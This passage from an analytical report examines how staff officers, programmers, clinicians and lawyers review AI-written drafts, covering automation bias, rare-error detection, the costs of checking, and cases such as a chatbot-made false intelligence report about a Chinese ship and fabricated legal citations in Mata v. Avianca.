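Results from the cadets are more encouraging. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the right answer, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for young, university-educated members of the public. These estimates adjust for accuracy in the practice rounds, which suggests that the cadets' greater skill does not explain the whole gap. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so skill may still explain a good part of the gap.

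### When errors are rare

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first examined it by varying how many images contained a target. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers, who were worse at noticing hazards when hazards became rare.

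One explanation for missing rare targets is habit. Someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row answers sooner, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes, and may stop looking before reaching the target. Another explanation is inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and their title states the conclusion: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

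If attention is the main problem, extra time will not necessarily solve it. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, summarized in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection rate, but they also produced more false alarms.

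All of these experiments used pictures or road scenes, so whether the effect carries over to reading is uncertain. A reader has to take in each sentence to understand a written order, whereas someone searching an image can give up before looking at all of it. But a reviewer checking a draft against its sources can also stop early, and it is natural to do so after 20 checks have all confirmed the draft.

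Studies of machine advice also provide some evidence. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The effect probably carries over to source checks, though nobody can say how strongly.

How rare errors seem also depends on whether the reviewer judges each paragraph or the whole order as one item. If 5 percent of claims are false and the errors fall at random, about 40 percent of ten-claim paragraphs contain at least one, and so does almost every 200-claim order. At 0.5 percent, only about one paragraph in 20 contains an error, but more than 60 percent of orders still do. A section chief who reads a few paragraphs of each order would get used to clean text much sooner than an executive officer who reads everything.

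Checkers could therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors when the model is more accurate. They can still miss fewer errors in total, as these invented figures for a 200-claim order show.

| Model | False claims | Detection rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10 | 70% | 3.0 |
| Slightly more accurate | 8 | 60% | 3.2 |
| Much more accurate | 2 | 40% | 1.2 |

The number of false claims that reviewers miss is the total number of false claims multiplied by the miss rate, which is the share they fail to catch. As false claims become rarer, the number missed rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the total falls. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate grew about fourfold, so misses per 1,000 images fell from 35 to 3. A large gain in accuracy should therefore outweigh the rise in the miss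 rate, but a small gain might not.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equal. A better model may stop making the most obvious mistakes first, and the remaining errors would then be harder to spot even if they were no rarer. Officers who have seen fifty good orders in a row may also act on the next one with less hesitation, so each missed error would do more harm.

### Long shifts and interruptions

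Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing occasional signals during a long watch, typically declines as the watch continues. Vigilance research also suggests that people are more likely to miss rare items, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening work differs in an important way, because a mammogram stays in view until the radiologist moves on, while the signals in the vigilance experiments appeared briefly and then vanished.

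A draft order also stays in view, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can go back to it if there is time. An intelligence section watching a stream of incoming reports is closer to the original experiments. The brigade at Fort Polk handled about 100 spot reports an hour, so an officer who looked away for ten minutes would have had about 17 new ones to catch up on.

The only sign of fatigue with text so far is the late drop in accuracy in *Can Humans Tell*, where readers also became more willing to call items fake. People usually report fewer targets when targets are rare, so a tired reviewer of mostly correct orders could become either more or less likely to flag errors.

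Interruptions are a more obvious hazard in a command post than in a laboratory. An officer who stops at the ninetieth claim to answer a radio may resume at the hundredth without noticing the gap. This is a plausible guess, as no study of interruption or fatigue among staff officers checking machine-written drafts has come to light. At Fort Polk, the first draft of the defensive order appeared at about hour 13 of a 23-hour cycle, and the checking had to fit into the remaining hours, which suggests that the effect is worth measuring.

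No known published study has also measured how many fabrications reviewers in a command post catch at two different tempos, though one may exist, perhaps in classified form. Kahn and colleagues describe their 2026 results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but those results concern pictures of aircraft. Human checking under time pressure is already a political issue in targeting, where decisions can be even faster. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

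## How fluent prose and official format discourage checking

A reviewer without time to check every claim has to decide which ones to leave unchecked, often within seconds and mostly from how the text reads. This is a poor guide in a machine-written draft, because a model writes false claims as smoothly as true ones. An official format can mislead readers further, since they tend to take it as a sign that somebody has already checked the claims.

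### Deciding whether to check

A source check is worth making when it will probably prevent more harm than it costs. If a check always exposes a false claim, the reviewer should make it whenever

p × L > c

A check is worthwhile when p > c/L, where p is the probability that the claim is false, c is the effort of checking it, and L is the harm from letting a false claim through. Suppose it takes three minutes to look up a control measure in the division's order, and an invented one would force the battalions to spend two hours replanning. The check is worthwhile if p is above 3/120, or 2.5 percent.

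If 5 percent of the claims in a 200-claim order are false, the reviewer should therefore look up all 200, which would take ten hours. But the reviewer has to guess the error rate. If the draft reads so well that 1 percent seems more likely, then by the same formula the reviewer should check nothing, and can skip every claim while believing they have been careful. The Fort Polk staff had about ten hours left after the first draft of its defensive order, so a real reviewer would have to check only the claims that seem most likely to be wrong.

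When a person wrote the text, its surface features help a reader judge how closely to check it. An officer who was careless with the facts may also have been careless with the grammar or the paragraph numbers, so a messy draft deserves a closer look. That connection largely disappears when a language model wrote the text, but many readers still rely on it, as the earlier survey on hallucinations suggests.

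*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on why people accept wrong answers from AI systems. One explanation is that people do not work through the reasons a system gives. They may go by how fluent the reasons are or by superficial signs of expertise, or trust a system more because it gives reasons at all. Psychologists have also found that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, so the models probably learn to write at length. Length discourages checking because a 20-page summary looks thorough and takes much longer to check than a three-page one.

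Confident wording also misleads readers because they normally see only the words a model picked, not how probable those words were. If a model gave one phase line's name a probability of 95 percent and another's 30 percent, the two names would look equally certain on the page. Intelligence analysts express doubt with standard phrases such as "likely" or "with moderate confidence", but a model can reproduce these as part of the format without anybody having weighed the evidence.

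### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues at Princeton and Microsoft Research tested several of these cues separately. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions with definite answers, such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. Participants could open the sources ChatGPT offered but could not run their own searches. They treated contradictions within an explanation as a warning sign and looked for sources to confirm the details.

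In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, so they could control what each reply contained. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources, in all eight combinations.

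Explanations made people rely more on Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong. In signal detection theory, this looks mainly like a change of criterion, meaning a lower threshold for accepting any answer. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart.

An explanation, sources or both also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. A reader who finds the explanation satisfying has less reason to ask, but a follow-up question is one of the easiest checks available. Kim and colleagues cite other studies showing that models often change their answer when someone challenges it or simply asks again.

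A model's explanation of its answer is more text generated in support of that answer, not a record of how the model reached it, and it can contain fabrications of its own. A staff officer who asks a model why it placed a unit on a certain route may get a sensible paragraph about road capacity, even though road capacity had nothing to do with the choice. The explanation may still be useful if it contains facts the officer can look up, but its existence is not evidence that the route is right.

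The result for sources is encouraging, but Theta's users had clickable links and a single question to settle, whereas a reviewer with 200 claims may see a citation after each one and open none. In another study that Kim and colleagues cite, users of a search tool built on a language model rarely clicked on its links. An evaluation of popular search engines of this kind found that they often gave inaccurate sources and made statements their sources did not support, and a medical case study found that ChatGPT invented references. A reference to a numbered annex may therefore reassure a reviewer who never opens it, even when the annex does not support the claim.

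Participants relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. The researchers used contradictions that arose naturally in the models' replies instead of adding them at random, so those replies may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the finding agrees with what the first 16 participants said and with a smaller fact-checking study by another group.

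A model can also easily remove a contradiction without correcting the error behind it. Suppose an order lists two phase lines in the right sequence in one paragraph but reverses them in the timeline. If the staff asks a model to tidy the order and make it consistent, the model may change the correct paragraph to match the timeline. The order would then read better but still be wrong, and only a check against the source would reveal the error.

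### The report on a Chinese ship

A case that became public on 18 September 2026 shows how much an official format may matter. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran.

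An analyst at Special Operations Command had written the report. According to Israel National News, which retold CNN's story, the analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used an AI tool again to write this up in the format of a standard intelligence report and sent the result to military officials.

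Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints part of CNN's account of the military's preparations to intercept the ship. Four people described the plans, two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two people said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked into the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war."

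The first use of AI produced the false claim, and the second removed the most visible sign of where it had come from. An officer who saw the claim in a chat window could have recognized it as a chatbot's answer and might have asked what it was based on. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, which retells CNN's account, describes a standard intelligence report as the kind of document that military officials trust.

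That trust is normally sensible. Producing a report in the standard format used to take a trained person some time, and that person had usually read the underlying material, so the format was reasonable evidence of the reading. A model can now produce the same headings and phrasing in seconds, whether or not anybody has read anything. Officers further along the chain who used the format to estimate the chance of error were relying on a connection that no longer held.

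By the formula above, somebody should have checked the report at once. The possible harm was an armed clash with China, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of error would have justified many hours of work. We can only guess why nobody did. Perhaps each person assumed that someone earlier had checked it, or perhaps they felt they had to hurry because a ship carrying nuclear components would keep moving while they checked.

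The role of the format is also partly an inference. The claim may have seemed believable because the United States was at war with Iran over its nuclear program, and a shipment of this kind would have matched what officials already feared. Analysts also misidentify cargoes without using chatbots. People caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, although it is unclear what prompted them to look.

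### What remains unconfirmed

The whole story depends on unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific replied to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The two kinds of chatbot may differ little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of the commercial ones.

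TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* also notes that it is not known which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst realized that the chatbot had introduced an error. The case is evidence that review failed if a second analyst reviewed the report, but otherwise it shows only that a report can go out without review.

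News outlets that repeated the story also disagree about who combined the secret and public information, which affects how easily the analyst could have checked the answer. In The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture. Israel National News and Hindustan Times say the chatbot combined them. An analyst who had supplied all the material could have compared the answer with it in a few minutes. If the chatbot found the material itself, the analyst may never have seen the intercepts and would first have had to work out which ones the answer used.

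It is also unknown how often this happens. One source told CNN that such hallucinations were not an isolated incident in the intelligence community, but gave no number. Știrile ProTV reports that some veteran intelligence officials, including supporters of AI, thought AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share intelligence faster. Several sources also said that young analysts were used to the tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. These are opinions rather than measurements, and older officials often have doubts about how their juniors work. The claim about young analysts also does not quite match Horowitz and Kahn's survey, in which people with the most knowledge and experience of AI followed its advice least.

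In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, the intelligence analyst Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward speed and easy reading, and so gradually make it harder for analysts to withhold judgement until they understand something. He adds that the effect rarely shows up as an immediate error. He does not mention the ship report, but if he is right, it was unusual mainly because the error came to light within one operation, and a wrong judgement in a routine summary could go unnoticed for much longer.

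### Marking doubtful text

If a polished draft makes every claim look equally sound, one remedy is to mark the ones that need checking. A note beside the cargo claim that a chatbot had identified the material would have helped the officers who received the ship report more than a general warning, because they would have known which claim to check.

Developers can also show a model's uncertainty by highlighting text to which the model assigned lower probability or by having it write phrases such as "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues summarize several studies of both methods, which found that only some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on models appropriately.

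The probability of a fragment measures how well it fits the text before it, not whether it is true. A correct start time may get a low probability only because there are several correct ways of writing it. An invented phase line may get a high probability by its fifth appearance because the model has four earlier examples to copy. A reviewer who trusted highlights of low-probability text would check the correct start time and skip the invented phase line.

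Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlights on people whose task resembled staff work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the experiment, in which Accenture's business research professionals wrote two executive summaries of company profiles. They received a ChatGPT draft and the prompt that produced it, and could use as much of the draft as they liked. They had 70 hours to finish, and each summary would normally have taken one to two hours without AI.

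The researchers describe the highlights as friction, meaning a deliberate obstacle that slows people down enough to think. Participants were told that the highlights came from a tool Accenture might develop, but the researchers had made them with a mixture of algorithms and human work. The highlights were therefore probably more accurate than software alone would have produced.

One group saw a plain draft. A second group saw the draft with statements that might be untrue highlighted in orange, and below it a list in blue of things the prompt had mentioned but ChatGPT had left out. The third group saw the same marks, plus purple highlighting on passages that matched the prompt and trusted sources.

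| Draft | Omissions found | Time compared with the plain draft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17% | |
| Likely errors and omissions marked | 54% | No statistically significant difference |
| Likely correct passages marked as well | 48% | 43% longer on the first task, 61% on the second |

The group with plain drafts also missed more of the false statements than the groups with highlights, 31 percent more in the first task and 10 percent more in the second. These figures are relative, so they do not give a detection rate. Missing 13 errors in 100 instead of 10 is a 30 percent increase, and so is missing 65 instead of 50. The article also does not report how many correct statements people deleted because of an orange mark.

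The benefit is much larger for omissions, which readers find hard to notice. Without highlights, people found about one in six, and even participants who had a list of omissions below the draft picked up only about half. Some may have read the list and decided that an item did not belong in a short summary, and others may not have read that far.

Marking the correct passages seems to have been a waste of effort. It increased the time by roughly half, and the group that saw those marks found slightly fewer omissions than the group that didn't. If a six-hour review of a brigade order grew by the same proportions, it would take about 8.6 to 9.7 hours, and the extra time would have to come from the battalions' planning or from another part of the brigade's own. Marking only the likely errors and omissions seems to add much less time, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that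 it adds none, particularly as the article doesn't give the number of participants.

The highlights helped people while they were visible but don't seem to have taught them much. All three groups gave nearly the same answer when the researchers asked whether they had become more aware of the kinds of error to look for. The highlights also had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted language models. Staff officers who got used to such highlights might therefore check an unmarked draft no better than before and trust it just as much.

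Participants also kept most of ChatGPT's draft. Their final summaries were 60 to 80 percent identical to it by a measure of textual similarity, even though they could have started over. They were business researchers with nearly three days to spare, so they had more freedom to rewrite than a plans officer has at hour 20. In a headquarters, the first draft's wording and structure will probably survive even more often, along with any unmarked errors.

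## How much of the saved time checking takes back

A staff that has a model write its first draft saves time on writing, then spends some of it on checking. What remains depends mostly on how many claims the reviewer checks and how long each check takes:

net saving = manual drafting time − (time to obtain the model's draft + claims checked × minutes per check + time to repair errors)

The formula counts working time, so two reviewers who share the checks finish sooner but save nothing in total.

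Suppose an order takes 180 minutes to write by hand and 30 minutes with a model, and the model's draft contains 60 claims, 4 of them false. If each check takes 2.5 minutes, checking every claim takes 150 minutes, which is all the time the model saved, even before counting the time to correct errors. If the reviewer checks 30 claims at random, the staff still saves 75 minutes, again not counting corrections. Those 30 claims will include two of the four false ones on average. If a check exposes a false claim 90 percent of the time, the reviewer will find an average of 1.8 false claims and leave 2.2 in the draft.

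Correcting errors reduces the saving further. A full check finds 3.6 errors on average. If each correction takes ten minutes, because the timeline and the matrix also have to change, the staff spends 36 minutes more than it would have spent writing the order by hand.

The result depends heavily on how long each check takes, and published figures vary widely. For *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test set of machine-written claims, people labelled about 350 claims an hour as correct or incorrect, or about one every ten seconds. At that pace the 60 claims would take about ten minutes, but ten seconds is rarely enough to open a document and find the right passage. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 per claim for checking from scratch, with three annotators who recorded the web page and passage behind each judgement. If all of that paid for wages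 at $30 an hour, each annotator spent about five minutes per claim. At five minutes each, the 60 checks would take 300 minutes, and the staff would do better to write the order themselves.

### Choosing which claims to check

Checking at random wastes time because some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose 20 of the 60 claims are start times, boundaries and control measures, and an error in one of them adds 120 minutes of replanning for the battalions, while an error in any of the other 40 adds ten minutes. If false claims are equally common in both groups, the choices compare as follows.

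| Claims checked | Drafting time still saved | False claims left | Time the battalions lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 min | 4.0 | 187 min |
| 30 at random | 75 min | 2.2 | 103 min |
| The 20 most consequential | 100 min | 2.8 | 43 min |
| All 60 | 0 min | 0.4 | 19 min |

Checking the 20 most consequential claims takes the reviewer 25 minutes less than checking 30 at random. It leaves more errors in the order, but the battalions lose less than half as much time to them. The overall detection rate is misleading because it is 45 percent for the random check and only 30 percent for the check of the most consequential claims, which is the better choice. Checking the other 40 claims after those 20 would take another 100 minutes and save the battalions only about 24 minutes.

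To choose this way, the reviewer has to know how other people will use each claim. A supply officer may not realize that a road name in the movement paragraph determines where the artillery can fire. If the reviewer overlooks five of the 20 consequential claims and checks five minor ones instead, the battalions' expected loss rises from 43 to 76 minutes, which is still less than if the reviewer checked 30 claims at random.

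People may agree about which claims matter. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two more annotators rated the importance of 50 claims that the first team had already rated, and all three sets of ratings matched for 96 percent of the claims. But the annotators were judging how much each claim mattered to the answer to a question. Judging what a claim will cause a battalion to do is harder, and an officer new to the headquarters might do it badly.

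The example also assumes that errors are spread evenly. If a model often invents control measures but rarely gets a unit's commander wrong, the reviewer should spend more time on control measures, but knowing this requires evidence of where the model fails. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem for a lawyer who drafts a court filing with AI. Without evidence of how the tool performs on that kind of task, she has to verify everything or accept a significant risk. Past experience may not help much, because a model's performance can change even while its name and version stay the same. The Fort Polk captains' list of errors is a useful start for a staff, but it leaves out how often each error occurs and would need updating whenever the model changed.

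### Review when output doubles

Software companies keep unusually good records of what happens to review when AI speeds up writing code. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change takes effect, much as a section chief reads an annex before the commander signs.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI within a year. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

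Human review did not keep up with the volume of pull requests, which had tripled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People still commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, by these figures, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

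A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written code changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to final acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Much of that extra time could be waiting rather than reading, since the reviewers had longer queues.

The company does not seem to have had an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were followed by fixes no more often than by new features. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden decline but say that it could miss defects and problems that build up slowly. It is also less reassuring for a headquarters than for a software company, because programmers can run automated tests on a change before they release it, while an order may not be fully tested until the operation itself.

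These results come from one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and managers who were keen on them. Evidence from elsewhere is mostly similar. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites a software vendor's data on 22,000 developers, whose review time and bugs grew several times faster than their output. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

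*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people working on open-source AI projects reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people accounted for it. If the same is true of staff work, the average for a whole headquarters could suggest adequate checking even though the section that produces the most drafts hardly checks them.

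### Measured savings and reported savings

The research organization METR has directly measured the net saving for programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they knew well. The researchers allowed AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. The recorded times covered the whole job, including checking and repairing what the AI wrote.

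*IACDM* (2026), a paper on software methods, reports that tasks took developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken 96.

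The slowdown is probably out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. Those 10 took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers took an estimated 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no saving. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the largest savings. METR thinks AI likely speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

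The gap between perceived and measured time is more relevant to a headquarters, because most claims about time saved on office documents rely on people's own estimates. One example is *Beyond Productivity*, from the personnel software company Workday, which in November 2025 commissioned an online survey of 3,200 managers and employees at large organizations. They estimated how many hours AI saved them each week and how many they spent correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor AI output. The total hours spent fixing output came to 37 percent of the total hours saved, which Workday (2026) rounded up to "nearly 40%" in its announcement.

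Respondents estimated both totals, and they picked ranges rather than exact hours. If they overestimated their savings as the programmers did, rework uses up more than 37 percent of the time saved. They could also have overestimated the hours they spend on corrections, since annoying work tends to feel long. The Fort Polk captains' comparison of their speed with other brigades' is also an estimate.

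The two totals also cover different work, because people report hours saved on their own tasks and hours lost on AI output that came from someone else. Someone who sends out an unchecked draft can therefore report a large saving while colleagues report the hours lost dealing with it. A brigade staff could likewise send unchecked drafts to its battalions, and a study that timed only the brigade staff would show the time saved but miss the time the battalions lost.

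### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

In the first example, using the model's draft saves time only if checking takes less than 2.5 minutes per claim. Writing the order by hand takes three minutes per claim, and obtaining the draft takes half a minute per claim.

Part of those three minutes also goes to looking things up. An officer who writes a boundary into an order by hand normally copies it from the division's order, so the writing includes a source check. When a model drafts the order, the officer skips that lookup and the reviewer has to do it instead. The staff therefore saves only the composing, formatting and typing. That could be most of the work for a synchronization matrix that restates decisions the staff has already made, but much less for an intelligence estimate full of new facts.

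*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues, contrary to the reply, that as AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers have a correspondingly greater duty to verify its output, so the net value is often negligible. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) hypothesizes that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers trust AI more. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes Yuvaraj's conclusion that people overestimate AI's value to lawyers because they underestimate the burden of verification.

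Yuvaraj has not measured how much time checking takes, as a practitioner objected in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), adding that lawyers adopt AI for particular parts of a case and can leave it out of the others. The accounting supports this objection, because the stakes can oblige a lawyer to check every claim but do not make each lookup take longer. If the 60 lookups took one minute each, the staff could check all of them and still keep 90 minutes. Yuvaraj is more likely to be right about documents in which nearly every sentence needs a slow source check and an error would be serious, as is the case in much of operational planning.

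Some measured evidence comes from doctors. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians at an eye department in Kyoto prepared discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight physicians edited drafts from a Gemini model and nine wrote from scratch. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote 50 notes by hand and then edited a model's drafts for the same cases. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a third trial, in which participants extracted data from papers on infectious diseases with and without a model.

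| Task | Minutes by hand | Minutes with a model | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto: discharge summaries | 7.4 | 6.4 | No |
| Kyoto: referral letters | 2.8 | 3.7 | No |
| Seoul: emergency notes | 1.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Data extraction | 34.5 | 27.5 | No |

The Kyoto times are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and the Seoul times are medians. If the averages are reliable, the reply is right for three of the four tasks, but only the Seoul trial shows a clear saving. The physicians there had written a note on each case by hand, with only an hour's break before the second session. Like the plans officer at Fort Polk, they already knew much of what the draft should contain, so a reviewer would probably take longer to check an unfamiliar case.

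Half a minute of editing was also not always enough to catch errors. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, but the least experienced physician left it in.

The referral letters in Kyoto may have taken longer with a draft because they were short and the physicians had just summarized the same patient's case. The draft could save them little writing, but they still had to read it. Takayama and colleagues instead suggest that the fixed template did not suit how each doctor likes to write a referral. If either explanation is right, a staff should expect the smallest gains on short messages, though a sample of 17 can't show whether the delay was real.

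The extra effort did improve the documents. Specialists who did not know how each one was written rated the edited summaries 7.8 out of 10 and the edited referrals 8.0, compared with 6.9 and 6.8 for the handwritten versions and 6.0 and 5.3 for the unedited drafts. A headquarters might reasonably accept a better order with no time saved, but it should then describe the model as a way to improve orders and stop planning around a time saving.

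Handwritten drafts also need review, which the formula leaves out. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study of 100 hospital admissions, physicians revising summaries to a set standard changed 31.5 percent of the text in the model's versions and 44.8 percent in those by other physicians. If section chiefs would spend 40 minutes reviewing a handwritten order anyway, that time should be added to the manual total, and the fully checked draft in the first example then saves 40 minutes before counting repairs. But the amount of editing is a poor guide to how long checking takes, because a reviewer may need ten minutes to confirm a correct paragraph without changing anything.

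### Twenty pages instead of three

The time saved per page can also disappear because the model writes more pages. In the staff college exercise, summaries grew from rarely more than three pages to an average of 20. Thad Weist, the instructor who described the exercise in Small Wars Journal, writes that the longer summaries included updates to the commander's intent, guidance on reallocating close air support and many civil problems.

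Weist counts the length as a gain in depth, but he does not say who read the summaries, how long that took or whether anyone checked them. The students evidently used some of the model's output, since its reports of rocket systems near a river crossing led the division's intelligence cell to focus on particular areas. But a staff can act on one paragraph without reading the other 19 pages, so this does not show that the students read everything the model wrote.

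At two minutes a page, a 20-page summary takes 40 minutes to read and a three-page one takes six. If all 61 students had read one long summary, they would have spent about 41 working hours on it, compared with six on a short one. Checking would take far longer than reading. One reviewer would need more than eight hours for the long summary and 75 minutes for the short one, assuming ten claims a page and 2.5 minutes per check. The model produced updates every 24 hours, so checking a 20-page summary each day would be a full-time job.

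The model can save at most the time an officer used to spend writing a three-page summary, because no staff officer would have written 20 pages by hand. If that summary took 90 minutes, the extra reading alone would use up the saving as soon as three people read the long version. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports a similar problem in courts, which now receive more filings, each with more citations to verify.

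Weist himself warns that relying too much on AI in exercises could lead to "voluminous but shallow products". A page limit would be a simple remedy, since it would reduce both reading and checking. It would also force someone to decide what matters, though if that selection is left to the model, the reviewer has to look for omissions instead.

The instructors also fed the model's summaries back into the system as reference material, and by the third day it was projecting enemy movements five days ahead. If the model invents a rocket battery on the first day of an exercise, the battery can become part of the scenario, but on a real operation later summaries would draw on it as if it were real. A reviewer who checked the third day's summary against the first day's would find the battery there and mark the claim as correct. Only the original sensor or patrol reports could show that the battery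 did not exist.

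## What the sanctioned-lawyer cases show about review

When a lawyer files invented citations, a judge can question the people involved, sometimes under oath, about who read the draft and what they checked. The resulting opinions describe failed reviews in more detail than anything yet published about a military headquarters. A lawyer's duty to check a document is also similar to a staff officer's. Under Rule 11, which governs filings in American federal civil cases, a lawyer who presents a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. A judge can sanction, or penalize, a lawyer who has not.

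Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. In June, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 examples from 35 countries. By 10 October the total had reached 2,184, with 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The database has grown by about five cases a day since May, though some additions may be older decisions discovered late.

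We can learn little about review from most of the American entries, because in 885 of them the person at fault had no lawyer and probably had nobody to check the draft. Vaquill counts 587 entries that involve a lawyer, and some of those ended in a warning.

### Signing without checking

The first of these cases to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. In early 2023, the passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research and write a filing. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca told the judge that he had read it for flow and large grammatical errors. *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023) records that LoDuca looked up none of the cases cited in the filing because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

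Schwartz tried to check one of the cases, *Varghese*, but could not find it. He supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to get, since he did not believe ChatGPT could make a case up. Castel could not tell whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one. A staff officer who can't find a control measure in the division's order could similarly assume that it came from an amendment that has not arrived yet.

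The airline's lawyers reported two weeks after the filing that they could not find most of the cases. When Castel demanded copies, LoDuca submitted excerpts that Schwartz had compiled, and ChatGPT had written those too. The invented *Varghese* opinion named real judges, but it began as a wrongful death claim and turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. LoDuca could have noticed the change by reading the opinion carefully, without a legal database. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

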